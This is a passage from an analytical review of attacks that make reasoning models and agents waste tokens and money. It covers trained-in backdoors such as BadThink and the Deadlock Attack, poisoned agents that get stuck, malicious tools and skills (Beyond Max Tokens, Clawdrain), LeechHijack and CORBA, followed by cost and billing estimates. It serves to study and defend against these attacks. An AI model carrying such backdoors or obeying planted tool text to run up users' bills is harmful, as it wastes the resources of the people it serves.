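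| Model | MATH-500, length | MATH-500, accuracy | GSM8K, length | GSM8K, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 17.6× | −37% | 62.6× | −82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 14.9× | −8% | 63.9× | −5% |
| OpenR1-Qwen 7B | 10.7× | −9% | 51.3× | −27% |
| Light-R1 7B | 16.4× | −23% | 57.4× | −86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 17.1× | 0% | 54.8× | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 12.1× | −8% | 59.6× | 0% |

The paper's headline is an increase of over 17 times on MATH-500 while the answers stay correct. The 14-billion-parameter model supports this. The highest factor, however, comes from the smallest model, which lost 37% of its accuracy. Two of the small models became nearly useless on primary-school maths when triggered. (By the formula in the paper's appendix, a negative number would mean an improvement. That can't be right for Light-R1, which would have had to solve at most 14% of these easy problems without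 the trigger.)

All of these numbers are rough. Liu and colleagues used 15 questions per model and problem set, so a single answer changes accuracy by almost 7 points. They also removed outliers and "degenerate traces" after checking the results, which may have excluded some of the attack's failures.

The share of examples that were poisoned made little difference. With the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500, the factor was 17.3 at 10% and 17.1 at 40%. The attack may work with less than 10%, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that. Ten percent of 500 examples is only 50, which an insider could easily add, but 10% of a large public dataset would be a lot for a contributor to add.

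The factors are much higher on GSM8K than on MATH-500. Liu and colleagues suggest that GSM8K's shorter, less structured problems lead to more open-ended reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the added passage is about the same length for every question, so the factor is larger where normal traces are short, as it was with Chatter Attack. On problems from AIME, a difficult school maths competition, the factor was only about 5.

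As the paper describes the method, all the poisoned examples use the same passage, so the model may recite much the same text whatever the question. This would be obvious to anyone who compared two triggered traces. The paper tests stealth by training a classifier to tell clean traces from triggered ones using features such as word length and punctuation, which doesn't check for this repetition. The classifier was right 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It was right 89% of the time on a cruder version of the attack, which repeats the original reasoning several times. Those percentages match six ninths and eight ninths after rounding, so the test set may have been tiny.

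In the cruder version, when the training examples repeated the reasoning six times, traces on MATH-500 grew 2.8-fold, but with nine repetitions they grew 37-fold. Nine copies of a trace can't account for that increase, so the model had probably learned to keep repeating itself, which is unbounded drift rather than overthinking.

Liu and colleagues also compared BadThink with OverThink, which plants decoy problems in text that an unmodified model reads. They counted an attack as successful if the trace was more than twice the median length of clean traces. BadThink succeeded in 94% of runs on the 14-billion-parameter model, and OverThink in 20%. Nearly all of OverThink's traces stayed below 3,000 tokens, while BadThink's often exceeded 10,000.

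Twice the median is a low threshold that, if anything, overstates OverThink's success, since a hard question can easily produce a trace of that length without any attack. But BadThink's attacker has changed the model's training, which OverThink's attacker doesn't do. The comparison shows how much more reliable an attack becomes with that access, not that OverThink is generally weak. OverThink did far better in its own experiments on other models and tasks.

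### The Deadlock Attack

The Deadlock Attack of Zhang and colleagues turns one rarely used token into a trigger by changing its embedding, so it needs no poisoned examples. An embedding is the list of numbers that a language model looks up for a token and uses in all its further calculations. The attacker then publishes the altered model.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the new embedding using worked solutions to 20 maths problems. They adjusted its numbers to make the model as likely as possible to write a word such as "Wait" or "But" whenever it finishes a sentence. Such words usually introduce a doubt or a new line of reasoning, so the model keeps reasoning when it should conclude. They also affect the length of ordinary traces. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), making 50 such words less likely shortened the traces of compressed models by 12% to 23%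 without reducing accuracy.

The researchers first hoped to attack models without altering them, by finding ordinary text with the same effect as the new embedding. But the effect disappeared when they replaced the embedding with that of the closest existing token, and several ways of making the effect more robust didn't help. The attacker therefore has to control the weights.

In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues fed the new embedding directly into the 8-billion-parameter R1-Llama. On 50 GSM8K problems, its average output rose from 921 tokens to 4,000, the limit they had set. They then planted the backdoor in four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and tested each on three sets of maths problems. Every triggered run reached the 4,000-token limit. Normal runs averaged between 525 and 1,631 tokens, so triggered runs were only about 2.5 to 7.6 times as long.

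These factors depend on the limit as much as on the attack. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on two models with a limit of 20,000 tokens:

| Problems | Phi-RM, normal → triggered | Factor | R1-Llama, normal → triggered | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,098 → 19,357 | 17.6 | 709 → 20,000 | 28.2 |
| MATH-500 | 3,620 → 19,899 | 5.5 | 3,852 → 20,000 | 5.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, maths questions | 3,252 → 19,936 | 6.1 | 3,596 → 20,000 | 5.6 |
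| AIME | 12,004 → 19,639 | 1.6 | 12,367 → 20,000 | 1.6 |

The models normally think for a long time on AIME, so the attack lengthens their thinking by only about 60%, and 13% to 17% of normal runs already reach the limit.

The experiments show only that the model was still writing at the token limit, although the paper calls these loops infinite. With the higher limit, R1-Llama never stopped, while 2% to 7% of Phi-RM's runs did. On GSM8K, 6% of Phi-RM's runs ended before the limit, and the reported averages imply that they ended after about 9,300 tokens. Some of the remaining runs might also have ended if the limit had been higher. Whether the loops are truly infinite makes little difference to an operator with a limit of 20,000 or 32,000 tokens.

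Unlike the other two backdoors, the Deadlock Attack doesn't preserve the answer, because a run that reaches the limit ends without one. The published examples don't look much like reasoning either, since they soon turn into broken sentences of mostly "wait" and "but", unrelated to the problem. In the terms of the survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, this is unbounded drift, even though the attack started from a habit associated with overthinking.

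Without the trigger, the attack is very hard to notice, because the model handles all other tokens as before. After the change, Phi-RM's accuracy on questions without the trigger fell from 86% to 76% in a test of 50 questions, but rose from 82% to 84% in a test of 500. The change shouldn't affect these questions at all, so the ten-point drop was almost certainly chance. Small samples are therefore unreliable, and BadThink's accuracy figures come from even fewer questions.

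### When extra reasoning is wasted

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of overthinking. In verbose overthinking, the model reaches a correct answer and keeps reasoning without changing it, which only wastes computation. In harmful overthinking, the extra reasoning leads the model to abandon its correct answer.

Both definitions concern what happens after the model has found the answer, so they work poorly for BadThink, which puts its filler before the real reasoning. A triggered trace may reach its answer only near the end, and a test for redundant text after the answer could rate it as efficient. Cutting the trace short would expose the filler only if the model could solve the problem without the reasoning that follows it.

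Another approach is to ask what the extra tokens achieve. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, propose this score for comparing a reasoning model with a version that doesn't reason:

score = gain in accuracy, in percentage points ÷ (tokens with reasoning ÷ tokens without)

A score of 1 marks the point where extra reasoning counts as worthwhile, so using five times as many tokens has to raise accuracy by five points. This threshold is a convention, and someone who badly needs a correct answer might accept a much smaller gain. In 151 test runs, reasoning scored highest on competition maths, programming and following detailed instructions, where later steps depend on earlier ones. It did little for questions that mainly test knowledge, since thinking longer can't supply a missing fact. The final increase in reasoning effort often added little accuracy too. Raising GPT-5.5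 from its second-highest setting to its highest improved accuracy on difficult science questions by only 0.3 points.

The score can help decide whether extra reasoning is worthwhile, but it doesn't measure the size of a backdoor attack. BadReasoner raised the smallest DeepSeek model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 36 points with 3.2 times the tokens. That gives a score of about 11, which makes the attack look worthwhile. The same backdoor scores zero for QwQ-32B on GSM8K because accuracy didn't improve. BadThink also scores zero on the 14-billion-parameter model, although it used 17 times the normal number of tokens, compared with about three times for BadReasoner. The two scores are the same because zero divided by any number of tokens is zero.

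A fairer test would let an untampered model think for as many tokens as the backdoored one and compare their accuracy. If the untampered model did better, the difference would show how badly the backdoored model used its tokens. Neither BadReasoner nor BadThink includes this comparison. For BadReasoner, it could show whether the added checking steps are better or worse than a normal model's.

Extra reasoning can improve a model's answers and still not be worth the price to some users. In the tests by Du and colleagues, raising GPT-5.5 from medium effort to its highest setting improved accuracy from 86% to 90%, but increased the cost of the output for 200 questions from $28 to $80. A backdoor lets the attacker make this tradeoff, which the person paying could otherwise make through an effort setting.

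## How agent loops multiply the cost

Most of the attacks described so far lengthen a single answer, so the operator's output limit caps the waste per request. An agent, however, calls its model many times for one task. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the agent's software records each action and its result, and usually resends the whole history at the next step. An attacker who adds steps to a task can therefore make it much more expensive, even if the model writes little at each step.

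### How the input grows

Suppose an agent starts with *c* tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and user request, and each step adds *d* tokens to the history. The first step reads *c* tokens, the second reads *c* + *d*, and step *n* reads *c* + (*n* − 1)*d*. Over *n* steps, the model reads a total of

*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

input tokens. If *c* is 10,000 and *d* is 2,000, then 10 steps read 190,000 tokens and 40 steps read 1,960,000. Four times as many steps read about ten times as much. A wasted step also costs more the later it comes, since the first step reads 10,000 tokens and the fortieth reads 88,000.

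Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching. The server keeps its intermediate results for text it has already processed, and reuses them if the next prompt begins with the same text. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) lists providers' prices from January 2026. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic charged $3 per million ordinary input tokens, $3.75 per million tokens written to the cache, and $0.30 per million read from it. At these prices, the input in the example costs:

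| Steps | Input tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | $0.57 | $0.15 |
| 20 | 580,000 | $1.74 | $0.34 |
| 40 | 1,960,000 | $5.88 | $0.89 |

Caching makes the 40-step task 85% cheaper. But the cached part still grows with the square of the number of steps, so 40 steps cost almost six times as much as 10.

Real agents rely heavily on caching. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites records of 8,058 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, in which 95.6% of input tokens came from the cache. Cached input made up 58.6% of the bills, other input 30%, and output 11%. Doubling the output of such an agent would directly add 11% to its bill, although any extra text that stayed in the history would add more at every later step.

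The cost of an agent's run depends far more on the number of steps than on the size of each tool result. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) analysed 600 published runs of coding agents, with a median length of 60 to 134 steps depending on the model and software. The number of steps explained 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of a tool result explained 4%. The link between steps and cost is partly true by definition, because every step adds to the cost. Even when a tool is free to use, the model must still read its results, and *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) estimates that this reading accounts for 4% to 12% of the cost of a run.

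Shortening the history to save money can instead raise the cost. The cache works only up to the first change in the prompt, so the server has to process everything after an edit again at full price. Yang and colleagues tested a common method that hides all but the latest ten tool results. It saved 19% to 25% when cached tokens cost as much as new ones. When cached tokens cost a tenth as much, it raised the cost by 116% with one model and 87% with another. Agents also took more steps because of the missing information.

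An agent's electricity use may grow much less than its bill. In the small models that Ruf and Detyniecki tested, writing a token took at least 750 times as much energy as reading one. At that ratio, reading 1,960,000 tokens takes about as much energy as writing 2,600, and caching reduces it further. Yet at Sonnet 4.5's price of $15 per million output tokens, the cached input for the 40-step task costs as much as 59,000 output tokens. The ratio may be quite different for large models on busy servers, but an attack that mainly makes an agent reread its history probably still costs the customer more than it costs the provider in electricity.

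### Agents trained to get stuck

Gao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training can make an agent waste resources. They planted backdoors in three kinds of agent, using a short, ordinary-looking phrase in the request as the trigger. When the phrase was present, a coding agent wrote a program that never finished, an agent operating a computer ran a command that left the system waiting, and a shopping agent kept trying to buy a product that nobody could buy.

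| Agent and model | Poisoned share of training data | Stuck with trigger | Normal performance, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Llama-2 7B | 1% | 100% | 19.2% → 19.1% |
| Coding, Llama-2 13B | 1% | 100% | 21.6% → 21.3% |
| Operating system, AgentLM 7B | 20% | 90.0% | 66.8% → 64.5% |
| Operating system, AgentLM 13B | 20% | 100% | 68.4% → 68.7% |
| Shopping, AgentLM 7B | 20% | 97.2% | 97.6% → 95.6% |
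| Shopping, AgentLM 13B | 20% | 100% | 97.8% → 96.3% |

Normal performance is the share of programming problems the coding agents solved, and the share of steps the other agents got right. No agent got stuck without the trigger. A second set of programming problems gave similar results.

These results show that the backdoors are reliable. Gao and colleagues counted how often an agent took the action the attacker wanted, but did not report the tokens, energy or money it used. The coding and operating-system agents need to write only a few tokens to get stuck. An endless program keeps a processor busy, while a waiting command uses hardly any computation. A time limit would stop either one. Only the shopping agent clearly repeats the expensive cycle of calling the model, acting and reading the result, and that attack also requires the attacker to put a broken product on the shopping site.

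The attacker needs a lot of access too. Gao and colleagues assume full control of the training, as in their tests on open models, and for two of the agents they poisoned a fifth of the data. The test sets behind the 90.0% and 97.2% figures may have been small, since those figures match 18 out of 20 and 35 out of 36. The models were also weak by current standards. A more capable agent might notice that a purchase had failed several times and give up, though nobody seems to have tested this.

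### Little newer research on trained-in waste

Few researchers have followed this up. Most work on agent backdoors concerns harmful actions rather than cost. *Kerkoporta* (2026), for example, covers backdoors that make a coding agent run a command, write a file or contact another computer. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which poisoning a tiny share of the agent recordings used for training planted a backdoor and even improved performance on ordinary tasks. This result makes poisoned agent data a realistic concern, but it doesn't show that such data can teach an agent to make redundant calls without ruining its work.

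The closest newer experiment slows down each step instead of adding steps. *SlowBA* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) attacked a 3-billion-parameter agent that looks at a screen and decides where to click. The poisoned training made the agent reason at length whenever an ordinary-looking pop-up notification appeared. The attacker only needs to change what appears on the screen, not the user's request.

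On web pages, the pop-up increased the average response from 158 tokens to 722, a factor of 4.6. Response time rose by 67% and energy use by 65%. On desktop and Android screens, responses were 3.6 and 2.8 times as long, and energy use rose by 31% and 25%, respectively. When the agent bought a ticket on a Chinese railway website, the pop-up increased the time from 9.0 seconds to 15.5.

Li, Lan and colleagues say the attack largely preserves accuracy. This is true on desktop and Android screens, but on web pages the backdoored agent's accuracy fell from 63% without the pop-up to 49% with it. The pop-up also distracted the original agent, whose accuracy fell from 67.5% to 60.5%, so only about half of the backdoored agent's drop seems to come from the backdoor. Some of the absolute measurements are hard to believe. A 158-token response supposedly took 114 seconds on average, more than ten times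 as long as the whole ticket purchase, so that figure probably doesn't describe a single response.

The experiment didn't measure how the extra text affects a long task. If the agent's software keeps the reasoning in the history, the extra 565 tokens per step increase *d*, and over 10 steps the model rereads about 25,000 more tokens. Some software discards the reasoning after each step, so the extra tokens don't accumulate.

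Extra calls, like long answers, can also be a side effect of normal training. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems raised the number of steps with tool calls from 2.2 to 6.8 in a 7-billion-parameter model. *CARE-PO* (2026) describes agents that repeat earlier calls, learn nothing new, and often continue until they reach the call limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) report that agents can also run out of control by accident.

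### Malicious tools and normal models

There is much more evidence for attacks through an agent's tools. The agent calls a malicious tool, reads its output and does unnecessary work as a result, although nobody has altered the model. Removing the tool ends the attack, whereas a trained-in backdoor stays in the weights whichever tools the agent uses.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to third-party tools. Their attacker controls one tool server and can change only the text that the agent sees. The tool still returns the correct result, but first it keeps the agent writing long, useless tool calls. An automated search adjusts the wording to make these calls longer and the attack more reliable.

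Agent loops let an attack get around the usual output limit. If a model can write at most *R* tokens per response, an attack on a single response can waste no more than *R* tokens. An agent that takes *n* steps can write up to *nR* tokens without exceeding the limit at any step.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues tested six open models on 464 requests from two sets of tool-use tasks. Normal runs averaged between 87 and 1,298 output tokens, depending on the model and task set. Under attack, the averages were between 57,255 and 90,298. These are the results with the smallest and largest factors, and two others:

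| Model and task set | Output tokens, normal → attacked | Factor | Correct when normal | Attack worked and answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 → 85,037 | 66 | 90.4% | 84.3% |
| Qwen-3-32B, ToolBench | 638 → 65,273 | 102 | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ToolBench | 260 → 81,830 | 315 | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 → 57,255 | 658 | 83.8% | 78.2% |

As with Chatter Attack, the largest factor of increase is due to a short normal output. Mistral's output grew by the largest factor, but this attack added only 57,000 tokens to it, compared with about 84,000 to Seed-32B's.

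The agents usually still completed their tasks. The figures in the last column were 2 to 19 percentage points below normal accuracy, but they don't separate runs in which the agent failed the task from runs in which it ignored the attack.

An attacker doesn't need much optimisation to waste a lot of tokens. A hand-written version of the malicious text, without the automated search, produced between 33,000 and 71,000 output tokens. The search mostly made the attack more reliable. On Qwen-3-32B, for example, it raised the share of runs with both a successful attack and a correct answer from 51% to 81%.

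The attack also raised Llama-3.3-70B's energy use on ToolBench from 5.6 watt-hours to 3,159, a factor of 561. That is more than the 315-fold increase in output, perhaps because generating each token takes more energy when the history is long. Peak use of the memory for stored intermediate results rose from below 1% to between 35% and 74%. An ordinary workload on the same machine ran about half as fast on average.

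The experiment ran in a simulator with canned tool results, and every task needed only one tool. Real agents often start with a large context and take many steps even without an attack, so the same amount of waste would be a much smaller multiple of their normal usage. The headline factors leave out input tokens. The researchers gave a competing method six tool calls to match their own attack, which suggests that each call added roughly 10,000 to 15,000 tokens. If six calls add 12,000 tokens each and the agent keeps them all in its history, the model rereads another 180,000 tokens.

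Text that an agent reads elsewhere can have a similar effect. *OTora* (2026) describes planted content that makes a normal model reason longer over many steps while the agent continues with the user's task.

### Clawdrain on three commercial models

*Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a malicious skill in a full installation of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can use a computer on its owner's behalf. Skills are add-ons that contain written instructions and sometimes code. The malicious skill provides the information the user asks for, but first makes the agent do unnecessary work over several steps. The user pays for the extra model use.

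Skills can raise an agent's costs even when it doesn't use them. OpenClaw adds the instructions of every enabled skill to the prompt on every call, which increases *c*. Once the agent uses the malicious skill, the unnecessary work also enters the history, so the model has to process it again at every later step.

Dong, Lu and colleagues used three commercial models through their normal paid interfaces, and tried the attack at three strengths. The table gives median input tokens for a whole request:

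| Model | Normal | Weakest attack | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 (4.30×) | 91,556 (6.86×) | 218,697 (16.40×) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 149,523 (2.77×) | 147,991 (2.74×) | 154,844 (2.87×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 256,792 (4.24×) | 229,354 (3.79×) | 310,394 (5.12×) |

Part of the unnecessary work was producing long stretches of text, and the models handled this differently. Gemini wrote some of the text itself at first, then created a script to produce it. Its output never exceeded 1,273 tokens, so almost all the extra cost came from rereading the history. DeepSeek used a script early on, so making the attack stronger barely affected it. It still read nearly three times as much as normal, because the script didn't remove the extra steps. Claude did more reasoning and trial and error, and made more attempts to recover from problems.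 Its output rose by a factor of 5.7 to 15.6.

Gemini's high factor is partly due to its small baseline. At its strongest, the attack added about 205,000 input tokens to Gemini's request, fewer than the roughly 250,000 it added to Claude's. The baselines were also typical requests rather than the same task without the malicious skill. When Dong, Lu and colleagues compared one Gemini run with a closely matched normal run, token use rose 8.9-fold instead of 16.4-fold. The attack added nine model calls and 56 seconds to that run.

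The paper's dollar figures come from token counts and list prices, with no discount for caching, although it describes its tests as using real billing. At those prices, Gemini's request cost 29 cents under the strongest attack and 2 cents normally, a factor of 14.8. But 91% of the attacked request's input came from the cache. At Google's January price for cached input, a tenth of the normal price, the attacked request costs about 6 cents and the factor is about 11. Caching therefore removes most of the extra cost in dollars but leaves most of the amplification. A few cents matter little for one request but would add up if the agent ran the skill on a schedule, a feature the researchers had turned off.

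Whether the user notices the repeated tool calls depends on the interface. A chat window may show them, while a terminal may replace them with short progress messages. In a scheduled run, no one may notice them until someone checks the logs or the bill.

Clawdrain's factors are far smaller than the 658-fold increase in *Beyond Max Tokens*, but they measure input to an agent that already reads tens of thousands of tokens for an ordinary request. The 658-fold increase is in output, on tasks that normally need very little of it. OpenClaw also lets a model write scripts to shorten the work, which the simulated agents in *Beyond Max Tokens* couldn't do. Clawdrain's lower range is probably the better guide for a working agent with general-purpose tools.

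### Why failed runs still cost money

Under the strongest attack, Claude filled its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. OpenClaw then shortened the history and let Claude continue, but Claude never returned the information the user wanted. It read about 310,000 tokens and wrote 5,333, which costs $1.01 at list prices, compared with $0.19 for a normal request.

Providers charge for the tokens a model processes even when the answer is useless, so the user pays for the failed attempt and may pay again to retry it. The token count in this case is partly an estimate, because Dong, Lu and colleagues combined the size of the full context window with the usage recorded after OpenClaw shortened the history.

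Measures of attack success can leave out the cost of runs in which the agent fails its task. *Beyond Max Tokens* counts an attack as successful only if the agent also completes the task. A failed run is easier for the user to notice, but it can cost as much as a successful one, or more.

### Making an agent work for someone else

An attacker may want to use the victim's computation rather than waste it. In *LeechHijack*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a tool that usually works normally but occasionally gives the agent an extra task. The agent solves it along with the user's task, and the tool sends the answer to the attacker. The backdoor is in the tool, and the model is unchanged.

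The attack succeeded in 77% of attempts with four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The extra tasks were exam questions, and each used an average of 18.6% as many tokens as a normal request. Most of these tokens went to rereading context rather than to the answer, so the attacker gets much less useful work than the victim pays for.

The attack is hard to detect from total token use, because an agent's use varies widely between runs. On one set of tasks, average use rose by 24% with GPT-4o but fell by 10% with Qwen and 8% with Gemini, even though the agents were doing extra work. Tasks took only 3% longer on average. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) extends the idea of hijacking to any valuable resource an agent can use. For example, an agent may refuse to reveal a password but still use the account for an attacker.

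### Spread from agent to agent

In a system of several agents, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a harmful message can spread. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CORBA*, gave one agent a message that made it repeat itself and pass the message on. They tested the attack on systems built with the open-source frameworks AutoGen and Camel, using four commercial models. It blocked an average of 63% to 100% of the agents in systems of three, and 30% to 92% in systems of ten. In networks such as chains, trees and stars, the spread peaked within four to eight rounds.

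According to the paper, CORBA works better than a simpler attack that instructs an agent to repeat an action and tell the other agents to do the same. This was true in the networks, where the simpler attack never reached all the agents, but the results were mixed when all the agents shared one conversation. With GPT-3.5-turbo in a five-agent AutoGen system, CORBA blocked 22% of the agents and the simpler attack blocked 74%.

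CORBA's results are also of little use for estimating cost, because Zhou, Li and colleagues measured the share of agents that stopped doing useful work but not the tokens or money the agents used. A blocked agent that keeps exchanging messages could be expensive, while one that sends a short reply and waits would cost almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues say in their survey that there is still little research on how the different parts of an agent system use resources, particularly agents' memory.

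## Who pays, and how much

A company that buys its model's output by the token can estimate the daily cost of an attack with one multiplication:

extra cost = *N* × *s* × *t* × *p*

*N* is the number of requests a day, *s* is the share the attack affects, *t* is the average number of tokens it adds to each affected request, and *p* is the price of a token. This formula gives the cost in dollars, while the earlier traffic-share formula gives it as a multiple of the normal cost.

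### A million requests a day

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and a normal answer takes 500 tokens. In one scenario, an attacker has planted a backdoor, and the 1% of requests that contain the trigger each produce 15,900 extra tokens. That is about as many as the poisoned GPT-4o of Gao and colleagues added when told to repeat something. In the other scenario, an always-on change adds 600 tokens to every answer, slightly more than FragToken's measured increase, which works out to about 510 tokens per request.

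The backdoor adds 159 million tokens a day and the always-on change adds 600 million. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's January 2026 price of $15 per million output tokens, the service normally spends $7,500 a day on output. The backdoor adds $2,385 a day, or about $870,000 a year, and the always-on change adds $9,000 a day, or about $3.3 million a year. With a model that costs a tenth as much, these dollar amounts would be a tenth as large. The backdoor would cost as much as the always-on change if 3.8% of requests contained the trigger.

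A backdoor that honest users trigger would cost much less. Li and colleagues built one that replaces a 30-token summary of a lawsuit with a 157-token one. If a tenth of the million requests were for such a summary and their wording triggered the backdoor, the extra output would cost $190 a day.

A limit on the length of each answer greatly reduces the damage from the 1% backdoor and barely affects the always-on change:

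| Limit per answer, tokens | Extra cost per day, backdoor | Extra cost per day, always-on change |
|---|---|---|
| 16,400 or more | $2,385 | $9,000 |
| 4,096 | $539 | $9,000 |
| 2,048 | $232 | $9,000 |
| 1,000 | $75 | $7,500 |

The table assumes that every normal answer is exactly 500 tokens long. Real answers vary in length, so a limit of 1,000 tokens would also cut off many legitimate ones. With the always-on change, it would cut off every answer.

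A limit on total spending has the opposite pattern. If the company allows $10,000 a day for output, the backdoor brings spending to $9,885, so the limit never takes effect. The always-on change would bring spending to $16,500, so the limit would save $6,500. But with steady traffic, the money would run out after about 14 and a half hours. The service would then be down for more than nine hours and turn away roughly 394,000 requests.

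These figures cover output only. In a chat, each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next message. Processing the 600 million extra tokens once as input would cost another $1,800 at Sonnet 4.5's ordinary input price, or $180 if they were already cached.

### Delay, capacity and electricity

An attack also slows responses for other users, ties up hardware, uses electricity and takes staff time. The token price of a paid service already covers the provider's hardware and electricity, so adding those to a customer's token bill would count them twice. A company that runs its own model has no token bill and pays for hardware and electricity directly.

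Queueing theory gives a rough idea of the delay. Imagine a server that handles one request at a time, in order, with requests arriving at random. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result, gives the average time a request waits before the server starts on it:

*W* = *λ* E[*S*²] / (2(1 − *ρ*))

Here *λ* is the number of requests arriving per second, *S* is the time one request takes, and *ρ* = *λ* E[*S*] is the fraction of time the server is busy. Because *S* is squared, a few very long requests lengthen the wait far out of proportion to their share of the work.

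Suppose the server writes 100 tokens a second. A normal answer takes 5 seconds, one from the triggered backdoor takes 164, and one from the always-on model takes 11. The average waits are then:

| Share of time busy before the attack | Normal wait | With the backdoor | With the always-on change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.1 seconds | 14.6 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| 50% | 2.5 seconds | 43 seconds | grows without limit |

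On the quieter server, the backdoor causes a longer wait than the always-on change, although it adds only about a quarter as many tokens. On the busier server, the always-on change creates more work than the server can do, so the queue keeps growing.

The table far overstates the waits on modern serving software, which handles many requests at once. In the test by Miao and colleagues, attacks barely lengthened the wait for an answer to start. But batching requests doesn't remove the extra work. If the capacity a service needs is proportional to its output, the always-on change would overload any service that already uses more than 45% of its capacity at its busiest hour. For the backdoor, the threshold is 76%. A company that needs ten processors at its busiest hour would need 22 with the always-on change and 14 with the backdoor.

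Electricity is a much smaller expense. Wang, Xiao and colleagues measured 1.72 joules per output token on a single processor. At that rate, the always-on change uses 287 kilowatt-hours a day and the backdoor uses 76, which would cost $29 and $8 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A large model spread over many processors could use several times as much per token, but the electricity would still cost little next to the $9,000 a customer would pay for the same tokens. A company that runs its own model therefore loses money mainly on the processors it has to buy or rent.

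Investigating the attack costs about the same whether the waste is large or small, because someone has to rule out heavier traffic, harder questions and a recent software change before suspecting the model. For the summary backdoor that wastes $190 a day, a week of an engineer's time could cost as much as several weeks of waste.

### Billing arrangements

Under per-token billing, the customer pays for the waste and the provider earns money from it. Li and colleagues explain that the price of an output token covers the time and energy needed to generate it and a share of the hardware. A provider with spare capacity therefore recovers its costs even on useless text, and loses revenue only when the extra work crowds out other customers. Some pricing schemes charge more at peak hours, and an attacker who sends the triggered requests through the victim's application could choose those hours.

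With a flat subscription, the seller pays for the extra computation. Li and colleagues contrast this with ordinary subscription software, where each additional active user costs the seller nothing. AI services sometimes combine a fixed fee with usage tiers, which passes part of the loss to the user. For example, a subscriber with an allowance of 50,000 output tokens a day normally gets 100 answers of 500 tokens, but only 45 answers after the always-on change.

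The most exposed party is probably a company that pays per token but charges its customers a fixed price. Suppose it charges $20 a month and a typical user sends 900 requests in that time. At $15 per million tokens, that user's output normally costs $6.75. The always-on change raises this to $14.85, leaving $5.15 instead of $13.25 for other expenses and profit. The company would lose money on heavy users.

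A company that runs downloaded weights on its own hardware may hardly notice the waste at night, when its processors would otherwise be idle. At peak hours, the same waste delays users or forces the company to add processors. If the company rents processors from a cloud provider that adds more automatically, the waste increases its bill.

A customer who discovers the attack may struggle to get a refund, since the provider did generate the tokens. It makes more sense to claim against the contractor or publisher who supplied the model, but the customer would have to show that the extra length was deliberate, and ordinary training also tends to lengthen answers.

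### Denial of wallet

A denial-of-wallet attack harms someone by running up their usage bill, whether or not their service goes down. The idea comes from cloud computing. When a company owned a fixed number of servers, a flood of requests could take its website offline. A cloud provider can add servers as traffic rises, so the same flood may leave the site running and increase the company's bill. Security researchers called this economic denial of sustainability. The term "denial of wallet" caught on later with serverless computing, in which a company pays each time the provider runs a small program for it.

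An attack on a serverless program usually needs many requests, because each run costs very little and has a time limit. The cost of a single request to a language model is far less predictable. In the million-request example, a triggered request produces almost 33 times as much output as a normal one. Always-on attacks differ even more from attacks on serverless programs, because the victim's own customers send all the requests.

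The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security risks, classes this kind of harm as "unbounded consumption". Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes an application that lets users run a model excessively and without control, which can lead to outages, financial losses and theft of the model by copying its behaviour. That definition fits sponge examples well, but it fits always-on attacks poorly because the users send ordinary requests in ordinary numbers and the model produces the excess.

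OWASP published a new list of LLM risks on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a security software company, attributes the rise to a new emphasis on cost asymmetry, where an attacker can cause expensive computation while spending almost nothing. Reasoning models and agents with connected tools make this worse. The entry lists "crafted prompts, stolen credentials, or manipulated workflows" as attack methods. It doesn't list training, but the separate entry for data and model poisoning, in fifth place, now includes tampering with fine-tuning. A trained-in attack belongs in both entries, because the attacker uses poisoning to cause unbounded consumption.

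OWASP (2026) bases the new edition partly on records of real incidents. According to Invicti, these records count for one quarter of the ranking and practitioners' votes for three quarters. The data come from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. Such databases mostly record flaws in products, so a company that paid an unexplained bill without reporting it would probably not appear in them. The move to sixth place shows that practitioners take runaway costs more seriously, but it doesn't measure how often they happen.

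MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. One of these is Cost Harvesting, in which an attacker pushes a victim's AI services beyond normal use to raise the bill. It falls under Impact, the category for the damage an attack does. NIST's broader category, attacks on availability, fits a server too busy to answer better than it fits denial of wallet, because in denial of wallet the service may stay available and only the bill changes.

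### Bills that nobody intended

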